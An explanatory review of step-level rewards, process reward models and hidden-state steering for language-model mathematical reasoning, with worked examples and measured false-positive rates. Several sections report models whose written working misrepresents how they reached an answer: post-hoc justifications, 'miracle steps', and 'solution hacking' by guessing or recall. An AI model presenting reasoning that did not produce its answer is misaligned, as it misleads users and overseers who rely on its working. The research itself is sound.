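# Step-level rewards and hidden-state control for more reliable mathematical reasoning in language models

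## What counts as a reliable reasoning step?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a mathematics problem, a current model usually writes out some working, called its chain of thought, before it states an answer. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) explain that this practice took hold because prompts that asked for intermediate steps often raised scores on arithmetic and logic tasks. They also warn that the written steps can contain contradictions, invented justifications, or explanations fitted to an answer after the fact. A correct answer therefore does not guarantee that the working is correct.

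Two lines of research try to make a model's reasoning steps more reliable. One changes training to reward good steps as well as, or instead of, good answers. The other acts on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. For both, it matters how much of any gain comes from the model and how much from the tools around it.

### One equation, solved three ways

Take the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 1, whose solution is x = 7. Here are three attempts.

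| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3x − 6 = 2x + 1 | 3x − 2 = 2x + 1 | 3x − 6 = 2x + 1 |
| Step 2 | Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 6 = 1 | Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 2 = 1 | Drop the x terms and add the plain numbers: 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Step 3 | Add 6 to both sides: x = 7 | Add 2 to both sides: x = 3 | So x = 7 |
| Answer | Right | Wrong | Right |

Solution A is sound. Solution B makes a mistake in its first line, where it multiplies the x by 3 but not the 2. Its next two lines follow correctly from that wrong equation. Solution C reaches 7 by a false rule, dropping the x terms, which works here because 3x and 2x differ by exactly one x. For 4(x − 2) = 2x + 2, which expands to 4x − 8 = 2x + 2, the same rule gives 10, but the correct answer is 5. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) calls a solution like C, which reaches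 the correct answer by incorrect reasoning, a false positive.

A step is one unit of a written solution, usually a line, sentence or paragraph, that a reader can judge by itself given what precedes it. By that definition, Solution B has one bad step and two good ones. Some graders use stricter rules. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the answer, and counted everything from there on as incorrect. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, also reject any step that builds on an earlier mistake, as well as any correct claim that rests on something the solution has not justified. Under either rule, Solution B has no correct steps. Both conventions are defensible, but a step score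 is hard to interpret without knowing which one the graders used. The arithmetic below is based on judging each step given what precedes it, except where the stricter rule is mentioned.

It also matters how much of the working a step shows. "Subtract 10 from both sides" names an operation without showing the equation that results. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. The training solutions restated the current equation after every operation, after every few operations, or never. Models that restated it often were more accurate and needed fewer training examples, and when their answers were right, the steps were more often sound. Models that never restated it did no better than a model trained to answer without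 working. Frequent restating also had a drawback, because an error in a restated equation tended to carry into everything after it. Nadgir and colleagues recommend restating the equation moderately often.

### How training turns a score into a habit

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. The model being trained is called the policy, and each solution, or continuation of a partial solution, sampled from it is called a rollout. A scoring rule assigns each rollout a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the text of high-reward rollouts more probable and the text of low-reward rollouts less probable. Over many rounds, the policy increasingly produces whatever earns reward.

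An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the quality of the intermediate steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use about the simplest version of each. Their outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and their process reward is the fraction of steps that are correct. The three attempts at the equation get outcome rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and process rewards of 1, 2/3 and 2/3.

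Much of the work on mathematical reasoning uses a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a rollout ought to do. GRPO does without it. For each problem it samples a group of rollouts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), scores them all, and compares each one with the rest of its group:

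advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. To keep the updates small, training limits how much shifting a token's probability can improve the objective in a single update, and penalizes drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

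Suppose the group consists of Solutions A, B and C, with outcome rewards. The average reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the advantages are +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. Training therefore reinforces the false rule in Solution C as strongly as the sound algebra in Solution A, and it penalizes the two good lines in Solution B along with the slip. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that this happens because GRPO with outcome rewards assigns one advantage to every step of a rollout. It also notes that the signal vanishes when all rollouts in a group score alike. The policy would have learned nothing from this equation if Solution B had also reached 7, by whatever route.

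With the process rewards, the advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training now lowers the probability of Solution C. Each rollout still gets a single advantage, but *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each step separately.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If only one of 64 rollouts is correct, that rollout gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each correct rollout when half the group succeeds. A lucky false positive on a hard problem can therefore be reinforced very strongly.

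### What it means to act on a hidden state

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is commonly thousands long. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates it using information from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

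After a model writes "3x − 6 = 2x + 1", its hidden states determine whether "Subtract" or "Drop" is more likely to begin the next line. A researcher with access to the model's internals can change those odds by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the hidden state after, say, the fifteenth layer and letting the remaining layers run on the result. Whether this makes valid algebra more likely depends on the numbers and where they are added. Steering vectors are one form of latent control, which means changing a model's reasoning through its hidden states instead of its prompt or written text.

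### Three measures that are easy to confuse

If the three solutions were a model's entire test, its final-answer accuracy (the share of problems with a correct answer) would be 2/3. Its step error rate (the share of steps that are invalid) would be 2/9, or 5/9 under the stricter rule that also counts every step built on a mistake as invalid. Its verified accuracy (the share of problems with a correct answer and only valid steps) would be 1/3.

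Verified accuracy can be far lower than the step error rate suggests, because one invalid step makes the whole solution invalid. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines a solution's score as the product of its step scores, each of which is 1 or 0. If each step were valid with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a ten-step solution would be fully valid about 60% of the time and a twenty-step one about 36%. Real errors are not independent, but the gap also appears in practice. When Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians grade olympiad solutions line by line, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

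Final-answer accuracy can be just as misleading. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated theorem prover to check each reasoning step on logic and language-inference tasks, not mathematics. Averaged over eight benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini gave the right answer 70.68% of the time, but it gave the right answer with every step verified only 21.51% of the time. The gap probably overstates how often the reasoning was bad, because a sound step also fails the check if it is mistranslated into formal logic or the prover cannot decide it.

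The name of a published measure is not a reliable guide to what it measures. The "trace error rate" of Uesato and colleagues is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. For the three solutions, it is 1 in 2. Verified accuracy equals final-answer accuracy × (1 − trace error rate), here 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Palandye and colleagues describe CoT-Pass@K, which measures whether any of K sampled solutions has both a right answer and valid reasoning, but the CoT-Pass@1 they report for their own models is plain final-answer accuracy.

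### Why the steps matter more as the answers improve

Most of the experiments on step-level methods use a few standard test sets:

- GSM8K is a collection of 8,792 grade-school word problems, whose reference solutions take between 2 and 11 steps in the test portion.
- MATH consists of harder problems at high-school competition level, with answers that a program can check; many papers use a 500-problem subset.
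- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number.

All of them are nearly useless for testing the best models. Pandit and colleagues cite a score above 96% for GPT-5 Pro on the 2024 AIME. The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath in 2024 because the older sets were becoming less able to distinguish the leading models. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score at launch was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

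A score like that doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, includes a comment from the mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the solved problems. He said the solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another contributor suspected that models failed a problem still unsolved at the time because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. According to QbitAI, Astra's solution to the last unsolved problem, also written by Pantone, was quite close to his own.

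An open problem has no known answer to check a result against. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that had needed repairs within days, which they call normal for frontier mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every inference mechanically. To find out whether any of the other results holds, a reader has to go through its steps.

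### Help from outside, and patterns that stay

A pupil might get full marks on problems about speed, distance and time with a formula sheet, but score far lower without it or when asked about taps filling a bath. A classmate might notice that all of these problems have the same form, an amount equal to a rate multiplied by a time, and apply it without prompting to taps, typists and trains. A test that allows the sheet may not distinguish between the two pupils.

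External scaffolding is help that comes from outside a model's weights at the time of use, such as a hint in the prompt, a search over many candidate solutions, a verifier that rejects bad steps, or a steering vector. An internalised schema is an abstract solution pattern stored in the weights, which the model can apply to new problems of the same kind without any prompt. Anand and colleagues argue that much of what appears to be reasoning in language models is a family of "scaffolded behaviors", and that a reported gain may come from the prompt or the verifier rather than a more general ability.

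A pattern can be internal to a model and still be incorrect. A model could, without help, apply the false rule of Solution C to every equation and get most of them wrong.

LogicTrack involves both kinds of improvement. In its main version, a theorem prover checks steps as the model writes and sends the model back whenever one fails. Hu and colleagues also trained models on about 6,000 records of such corrections, including a special marker for "go back", so that a model would catch its own bad steps without the prover. Finding out whether such a model has learned to check logic, or only where the marker tends to appear, would require testing it without the prover on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

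## What do models learn about steps when only the final answer is rewarded?

An outcome reward cannot distinguish Solution C from Solution A, but there is a good argument that it should improve the steps on average, because unsound reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.

### Why an answer-only reward can favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this argument into a theorem about GRPO. Suppose that a fraction p of the solutions a model samples for some problem are sound, meaning logically accurate and complete. A sound solution reaches the right answer with probability α, and an unsound one with probability β. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β and the standard deviation σ is the square root of μ(1 − μ). Putting these into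 the formula for the advantage gives:

average advantage of sound solutions = (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

average advantage of unsound solutions = −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If α is larger than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound solutions more likely. The theorem assumes that α is larger than β, which Wen and colleagues expect of a model trained on a great deal of text. It also assumes that the group of rollouts is large enough to give stable averages and includes both right and wrong answers.

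Take a model whose solutions are sound 20% of the time, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. The average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. Out of 100 solutions, we would expect:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sound solutions | 18, at +1.69 each | 2, at −0.59 each | +1.46 |
| 80 unsound solutions | 8, at +1.69 each | 72, at −0.59 each | −0.36 |

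Solutions with sound reasoning score much higher on average, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The whole difference comes from sound solutions reaching the right answer more often. Of the 26 solutions with right answers, 8 (about 31%) have unsound reasoning, and each of those gets the same +1.69 as a sound solution with a right answer.

In the bottom row, training favours the 8 unsound solutions that reached the right answer over the 72 that did not, which should push β up. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as spurious correlations weaken, but the reward does not ensure this. If the sound share grew from 20% to 50% while β rose from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy would climb from 26% to 65%, but 31% of the right answers would still come from unsound solutions.

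The first assumption can also fail. If the x coefficients in every training equation differed by exactly one, the false rule in Solution C would always give the right answer, and an outcome reward would score it the same as correct algebra. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a bias from pretraining can lead to right answers by coincidence, and that training may then reinforce the bias.

### How many right answers have bad steps?

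The 31% in the example comes from made-up inputs, but measured rates are similar. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions from three open models that could serve as starting points for reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning and found flaws in 20–40% of the solutions with right answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used Claude to judge 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.28% of those with right answers.

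In one example from Ye and colleagues, a model must find the smallest number of weighings that will identify the counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. These sides would not balance even if all the coins were genuine, so its deductions from which side was heavier were worthless. It still reached the right answer, which is two weighings.

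Both of those studies relied on a model as judge. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions from Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained with an outcome reward. The annotators found 152 false positives among 403 solutions with right answers, or 38%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 185 of the same solutions, including 144 of the 152 that the annotators had rejected and 41 that they had accepted. A false-positive rate from a model judge can therefore be several percentage points too high, at least by human standards.

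The false positive rate also depends heavily on the problems, so a single figure for a model doesn't mean much without the test set. In pooled results from the outcome-trained model and a second version that Mang and colleagues trained on rubric scores, the annotators rejected 14% of the right answers on MATH and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

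Mang and colleagues had Gemini draft a list of failure types from the outcome-trained model's solutions. Four annotators then checked and revised the list. Their final counts cover 131 flaws.

| Type | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The solution divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
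| Inductive overgeneralization | The solution checks a few cases and declares a general rule, which happens to be true | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The working is invalid or disconnected, then the correct expression suddenly appears | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The solution assumes, say, that a triangle is equilateral, and the best case is indeed equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error does not affect the answer, like finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

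These flaws are not equally serious. One extra line could fix a missing check that x is not zero, and many teachers would take off only a mark for it. A miracle step is more serious because the written working did not produce the answer. One example reaches x = −827 from a wrong equation, then gives the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the correct answer without any working. They made it output only a final answer and used beam search to collect its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

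Even with 64 guesses, blind guessing would succeed only about 6% of the time, because AIME answers range from 0 to 999. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some of the answers during pretraining and jumps to them when its derivation fails. They also consider other explanations. The problems were probably not easy for this model, which solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on a single attempt, even with working. The answers were probably not guessable from cues in the question either, because the recall rate was similar on OlympiadBench, where answers can be functions, intervals or algebraic expressions.

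This is suggestive, but the link to memorization is only correlational, as Mang and colleagues say. The probe shows that the model can reach the answer without written working, but not how it does so. A model that had never seen the problem might still narrow down the answer through computation in its hidden states, which could also make miracle steps more common. A causal test would have to vary whether the model had seen a problem while keeping the difficulty the same.

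### Do stronger models still do it?

On hard problems, early reasoning models often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Mahdavi and colleagues manually examined model solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among solutions with correct final answers, the reasoning was fully correct in only 12.5% of those from OpenAI's o1, 14.3% from o3-mini and none from DeepSeek-R1.

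Mang and colleagues tested four later models on 32 problems, chosen because their own small model sometimes answered them correctly but never by sound reasoning. Annotators found false positives in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. On one problem, Gemini and Claude found a repeating pattern in a sequence by enumeration and asserted without proof that it would continue. These figures are useful for comparing the models, but they are a poor guide to ordinary problems because of how the 32 were selected. The count for o4-mini may also be inflated, because the model tended to omit steps that annotators needed to see.

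The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from contests and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. It looked for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula instead of giving the derivation the problem calls for. It flagged 8.2% of right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro as hacked, 11.0% from Kimi K3, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 21.2% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 23.9% from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The figure was 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model included as a weaker reference. The share of all solutions flagged, right or wrong, also rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

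A hack can be a valid solution, so not every hack is a false positive. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. But the solution has no invalid step, because a number has only one factorization into primes and a matching product therefore proves the answer correct.

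Errors by the judge also make the measured hack rates uncertain. A panel of three models voted on each solution, except that no model judged its own work. On solutions labelled by experts with PhDs, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, since the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions. However, about 35% of those solutions were hacked. With the same error rates, the measured rate would be too high if the true rate were below about 30%, because there would be more clean solutions to flag by mistake. The low rate on textbook problems suggests that false alarms are less common there, but I would not treat the figures for the better models as lower bounds.

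Ren and colleagues also told models to derive their answers rigorously or say that they could not. On a hard mathematics subset, the strictest instruction cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined 27.3% of the problems. The share of problems answered correctly without a hack also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Hacks therefore accounted for a little over half of the lost accuracy, and the rest came from solutions that the panel would have accepted.

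None of this evidence isolates the effect of outcome rewards, because the companies behind these models use many kinds of training and disclose little about it. To isolate that effect, we need to compare the same model before and after it is trained with outcome rewards.

### Does outcome training improve reasoning or only find answers faster?

The best-known comparison is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, where Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models, meaning models before reinforcement learning, against versions trained on outcome rewards. They used Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative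 science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that outcome training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also causes it to lose some others. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. They also found that the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own likelier outputs, though they tested this on only two problems.

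Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that never reasons soundly but has a 1% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt would have a Pass@K of about 92% with 256 attempts. They therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a right answer only if the reasoning is also valid, so this model would score zero.

They applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with outcome rewards. The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the base model's training data cutoff. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and on AMC23, an easier contest set, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

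To test for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues manually checked every correct-answer solution to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one base-model case they could not decide. This is decent evidence that luck does not explain all the correct answers, but the AIME sample is tiny.

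The main weakness of the evidence on the other side is the judge. Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to check long contest solutions, running it several times on each solution and reporting results for lenient and strict ways of combining the verdicts. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, a model with many lucky guesses benefits, so this error should make the gap look smaller. But the judge could also reject sound reasoning that is untidy, which might unfairly count against the base model. The comparison also involves only one pair of models.

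*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why high-K scores could fall even while a model learns something. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise Pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions, which can hurt performance on other problems. In the paper's run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

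Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems and found some gains within the overall decline. During training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, though a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The losses seem to fall on problems where sound solutions are rare. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a correct one. This is plausible because if 1% of solutions are correct, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct solution about 92% of the time. If a model never reaches the right answer, outcome training has no success to reinforce, a limit that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*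 (2026) describes as a formal result. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a little guidance from a teacher model on selected problems made some successes possible, and Pass@256 then improved more consistently than with plain outcome training.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether a model's typical solution becomes sounder, and the other is whether the model can solve problems that were previously out of reach. Outcome training probably makes typical solutions to hard contest problems sounder. It does much less to help the model solve new problems, and often leaves it able to solve fewer than before.

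In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni (2025) used a measure based on formal logic to look for errors in models' reasoning steps before and after training that rewarded only the final answer. The steps became more coherent with one another, especially on problems that only the trained model solved, but greater coherence did not guarantee that a solution was valid or reached the right answer.

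### Flawed solutions help early and get in the way later

Ding and colleagues tested the effect of punishing false positives, which are flawed solutions with right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice, once with ordinary outcome rewards and once with Qwen3-32B checking the reasoning so that false positives counted as failures. The second model improved more slowly at first but ended up clearly better on AIME 2024.

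The slow start makes sense given how GRPO works. When a model is still weak, the only solutions in a group that reach the right answer may have flawed reasoning. If they count as failures, the group gives no signal, whereas rewarding them moves the model towards approaches that sometimes work. Once the model can produce sound solutions, flawed ones that reach the right answer still get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the sound ones. Ding and colleagues therefore call flawed solutions "stepping stones", and built a training method that penalizes them more as the model improves.

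Ding and colleagues found fewer flawed solutions on problems that a model already solved reliably. But during training with ordinary outcome rewards, which don't penalize flawed reasoning, the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed near 30% while accuracy rose steadily. In the numerical example above, sound reasoning and successful shortcuts likewise become more common together.

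Wen and colleagues got a more favourable result when they trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The share of correct answers that had valid reasoning rose from the first training steps and kept rising, though slowly. The two studies used different models and judges, so it is hard to say why they disagree. After 180 training steps, Qwen2.5-32B appeared to answer most of the easier training problems perfectly, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

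## How is a single step judged?

Training produces far more steps than people can check. With 64 rollouts per problem and ten steps per rollout, 1,000 problems yield 640,000 steps. Researchers therefore usually train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. The PRM learns from a smaller set of labelled steps, so its scores measure whatever those labels measure and reflect their mistakes.

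### Three things a step score can mean

A high score can mean that a step is logically valid, that the solution can still succeed from there, or that the step raised the chance of success. Suppose a model has correctly expanded the equation in Solution A to 3x − 6 = 2x + 1, and that it reaches the right answer, 7, in 80% of its attempts from this point. Here are four steps it might take next, with invented probabilities:

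| Next step | Valid? | Chance of reaching 7 afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 6 = 1 | Yes | 95% | +15 points |
| Double both sides: 6x − 12 = 4x + 2 | Yes | 75% | −5 points |
| Drop the x terms and add the plain numbers: 6 + 1 = 7 | No | 99% | +19 points |
| Subtract 2x, but slip on a sign: x − 6 = −1 | No | 20%, if the model catches the slip | −60 points |

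Doubling both sides is valid but makes no progress. The false rule from Solution C gets the highest score on both success-based measures. The sign slip is invalid and harmful, but the solution can still succeed after it.

A step's validity depends only on the problem and the text so far, whereas the chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, therefore distinguishes PRMs, which judge the current step, from value models, which predict eventual success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many papers call both PRMs.

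Some scores combine two of the meanings. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes a rule by Setlur and colleagues that adds the model's current chance of success to a multiple of the change in a second model's chance.

### Labels from people

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected at OpenAI. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, which a model based on GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 MATH problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and positive if it also made progress. They marked every other step negative. Needlessly doubling both sides of an equation would probably count as neutral, so the labels don't measure validity alone.

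The labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test problems, so their labels could still contain a fair amount of human error.

To get more from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current PRM. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. But it also left only about 14% of the labelled solutions with a correct final answer, so PRM800K probably contains few like Solution C, where bad reasoning reaches the right answer.

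For most of the dataset, labelling stopped at the first negative step. This saves money and avoids deciding whether a step that follows correctly from a mistake is itself correct. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that current reasoning models often notice a mistake and fix it. A PRM cannot learn to recognize the repair from labels that stop at the mistake.

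### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labelling is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, which a program can estimate:

1. Cut the solution off after the step.
2. Have a model, called the completer, write several continuations from there.
3. Compare their final answers with the known answer.
4. Assign a label. A "hard" label is 1 if any continuation is right and 0 otherwise, while a "soft" label is the fraction that are right.

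Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step to build their training data. At that rate, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations.

The hard label can be wrong in two ways. A sound step can be labelled wrong because the problem is hard. If the solution so far is sound but the completer succeeds only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. A wrong step can also be labelled right because the completer repairs the mistake or gets lucky. If that happens 5% of the time, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%.

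Sampling more continuations reduces the first error but increases the second. With 64 continuations, the sound step would have only about a 0.1% chance of failing every time, but the wrong step would have about a 96% chance of passing. Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared hard labels with their own labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. Agreement reached 86% with four continuations and then declined as they sampled more, which they attribute to false positives.

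Soft labels avoid this trade-off, but they still measure the chance of success. Even with unlimited sampling, the two steps would score 0.10 and 0.05, and a reader could not tell from those scores which step is valid. The evidence on which kind of label trains a better PRM is mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues found no substantial difference. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, found that a PRM classified steps with 70.1% accuracy when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference until they filtered out noisy examples, after which hard labels did much better.

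### Searching for the first error

Luo and colleagues at Google developed OmegaPRM, a method that makes sampling require much less computation. It looks for the first error by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of steps that could contain it.

OmegaPRM uses binary search to locate the error in a solution with a wrong answer. In a 16-step solution, it first samples eight continuations after step 8. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it treats the first eight steps as sound and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. Four such checks locate the error with 32 continuations, compared with 128 for checking every step. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree so that later searches can start from them. With the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labels, while checking every step produced 200,000. Binary search gives only a fourfold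 saving in the 16-step example, so most of that 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing continuations.

The search depends on every check being right. If the first eight steps are sound but the completer succeeds from them only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that the search will continue in the wrong half and mark a sound step as the error. To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model, but they acknowledge that the labels remain noisy. Their method also needs a known answer for every problem, as Math-Shepherd does.

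### Labels without sampled continuations

A more direct approach is to ask a language model whether each step is correct. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge 860,000 solutions that they had also labelled by sampling. They kept only the solutions where both methods placed the error at the same location, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. This low agreement suggests that at least one method is often wrong, or that the two measure different things.

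Lee and colleagues' method, CPMI, looks at how a step changes the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, relative to some wrong ones:

score = change in log probability of the right answer − average change in log probability of the wrong answers

Suppose a step raises the probability of the correct answer, 7, from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of a wrong answer, 3, from 0.2 to 0.1. With natural logarithms, the score is 1.10 − (−0.69) = 1.79. In practice, the method uses four wrong answers, which mostly come from the model itself. Without the wrong answers, the trained PRM ranked flawed steps above sound ones more than half the time.

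CPMI took 16% as long as sampling eight continuations per step and generated 2% as many tokens. But its score measures progress towards a known answer, not whether the step is valid. The false rule in Solution C would probably score well, because it makes 7 much more likely.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, insert the errors themselves, so they know in advance where the first error is. They start with a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has verified, and corrupt one step. For most types of error, the prover then checks that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. A program recalculates the later steps to be consistent with the error, and a final stage translates the chain into ordinary language. However, the errors come from templates and may not resemble the mistakes that models make in mathematics.

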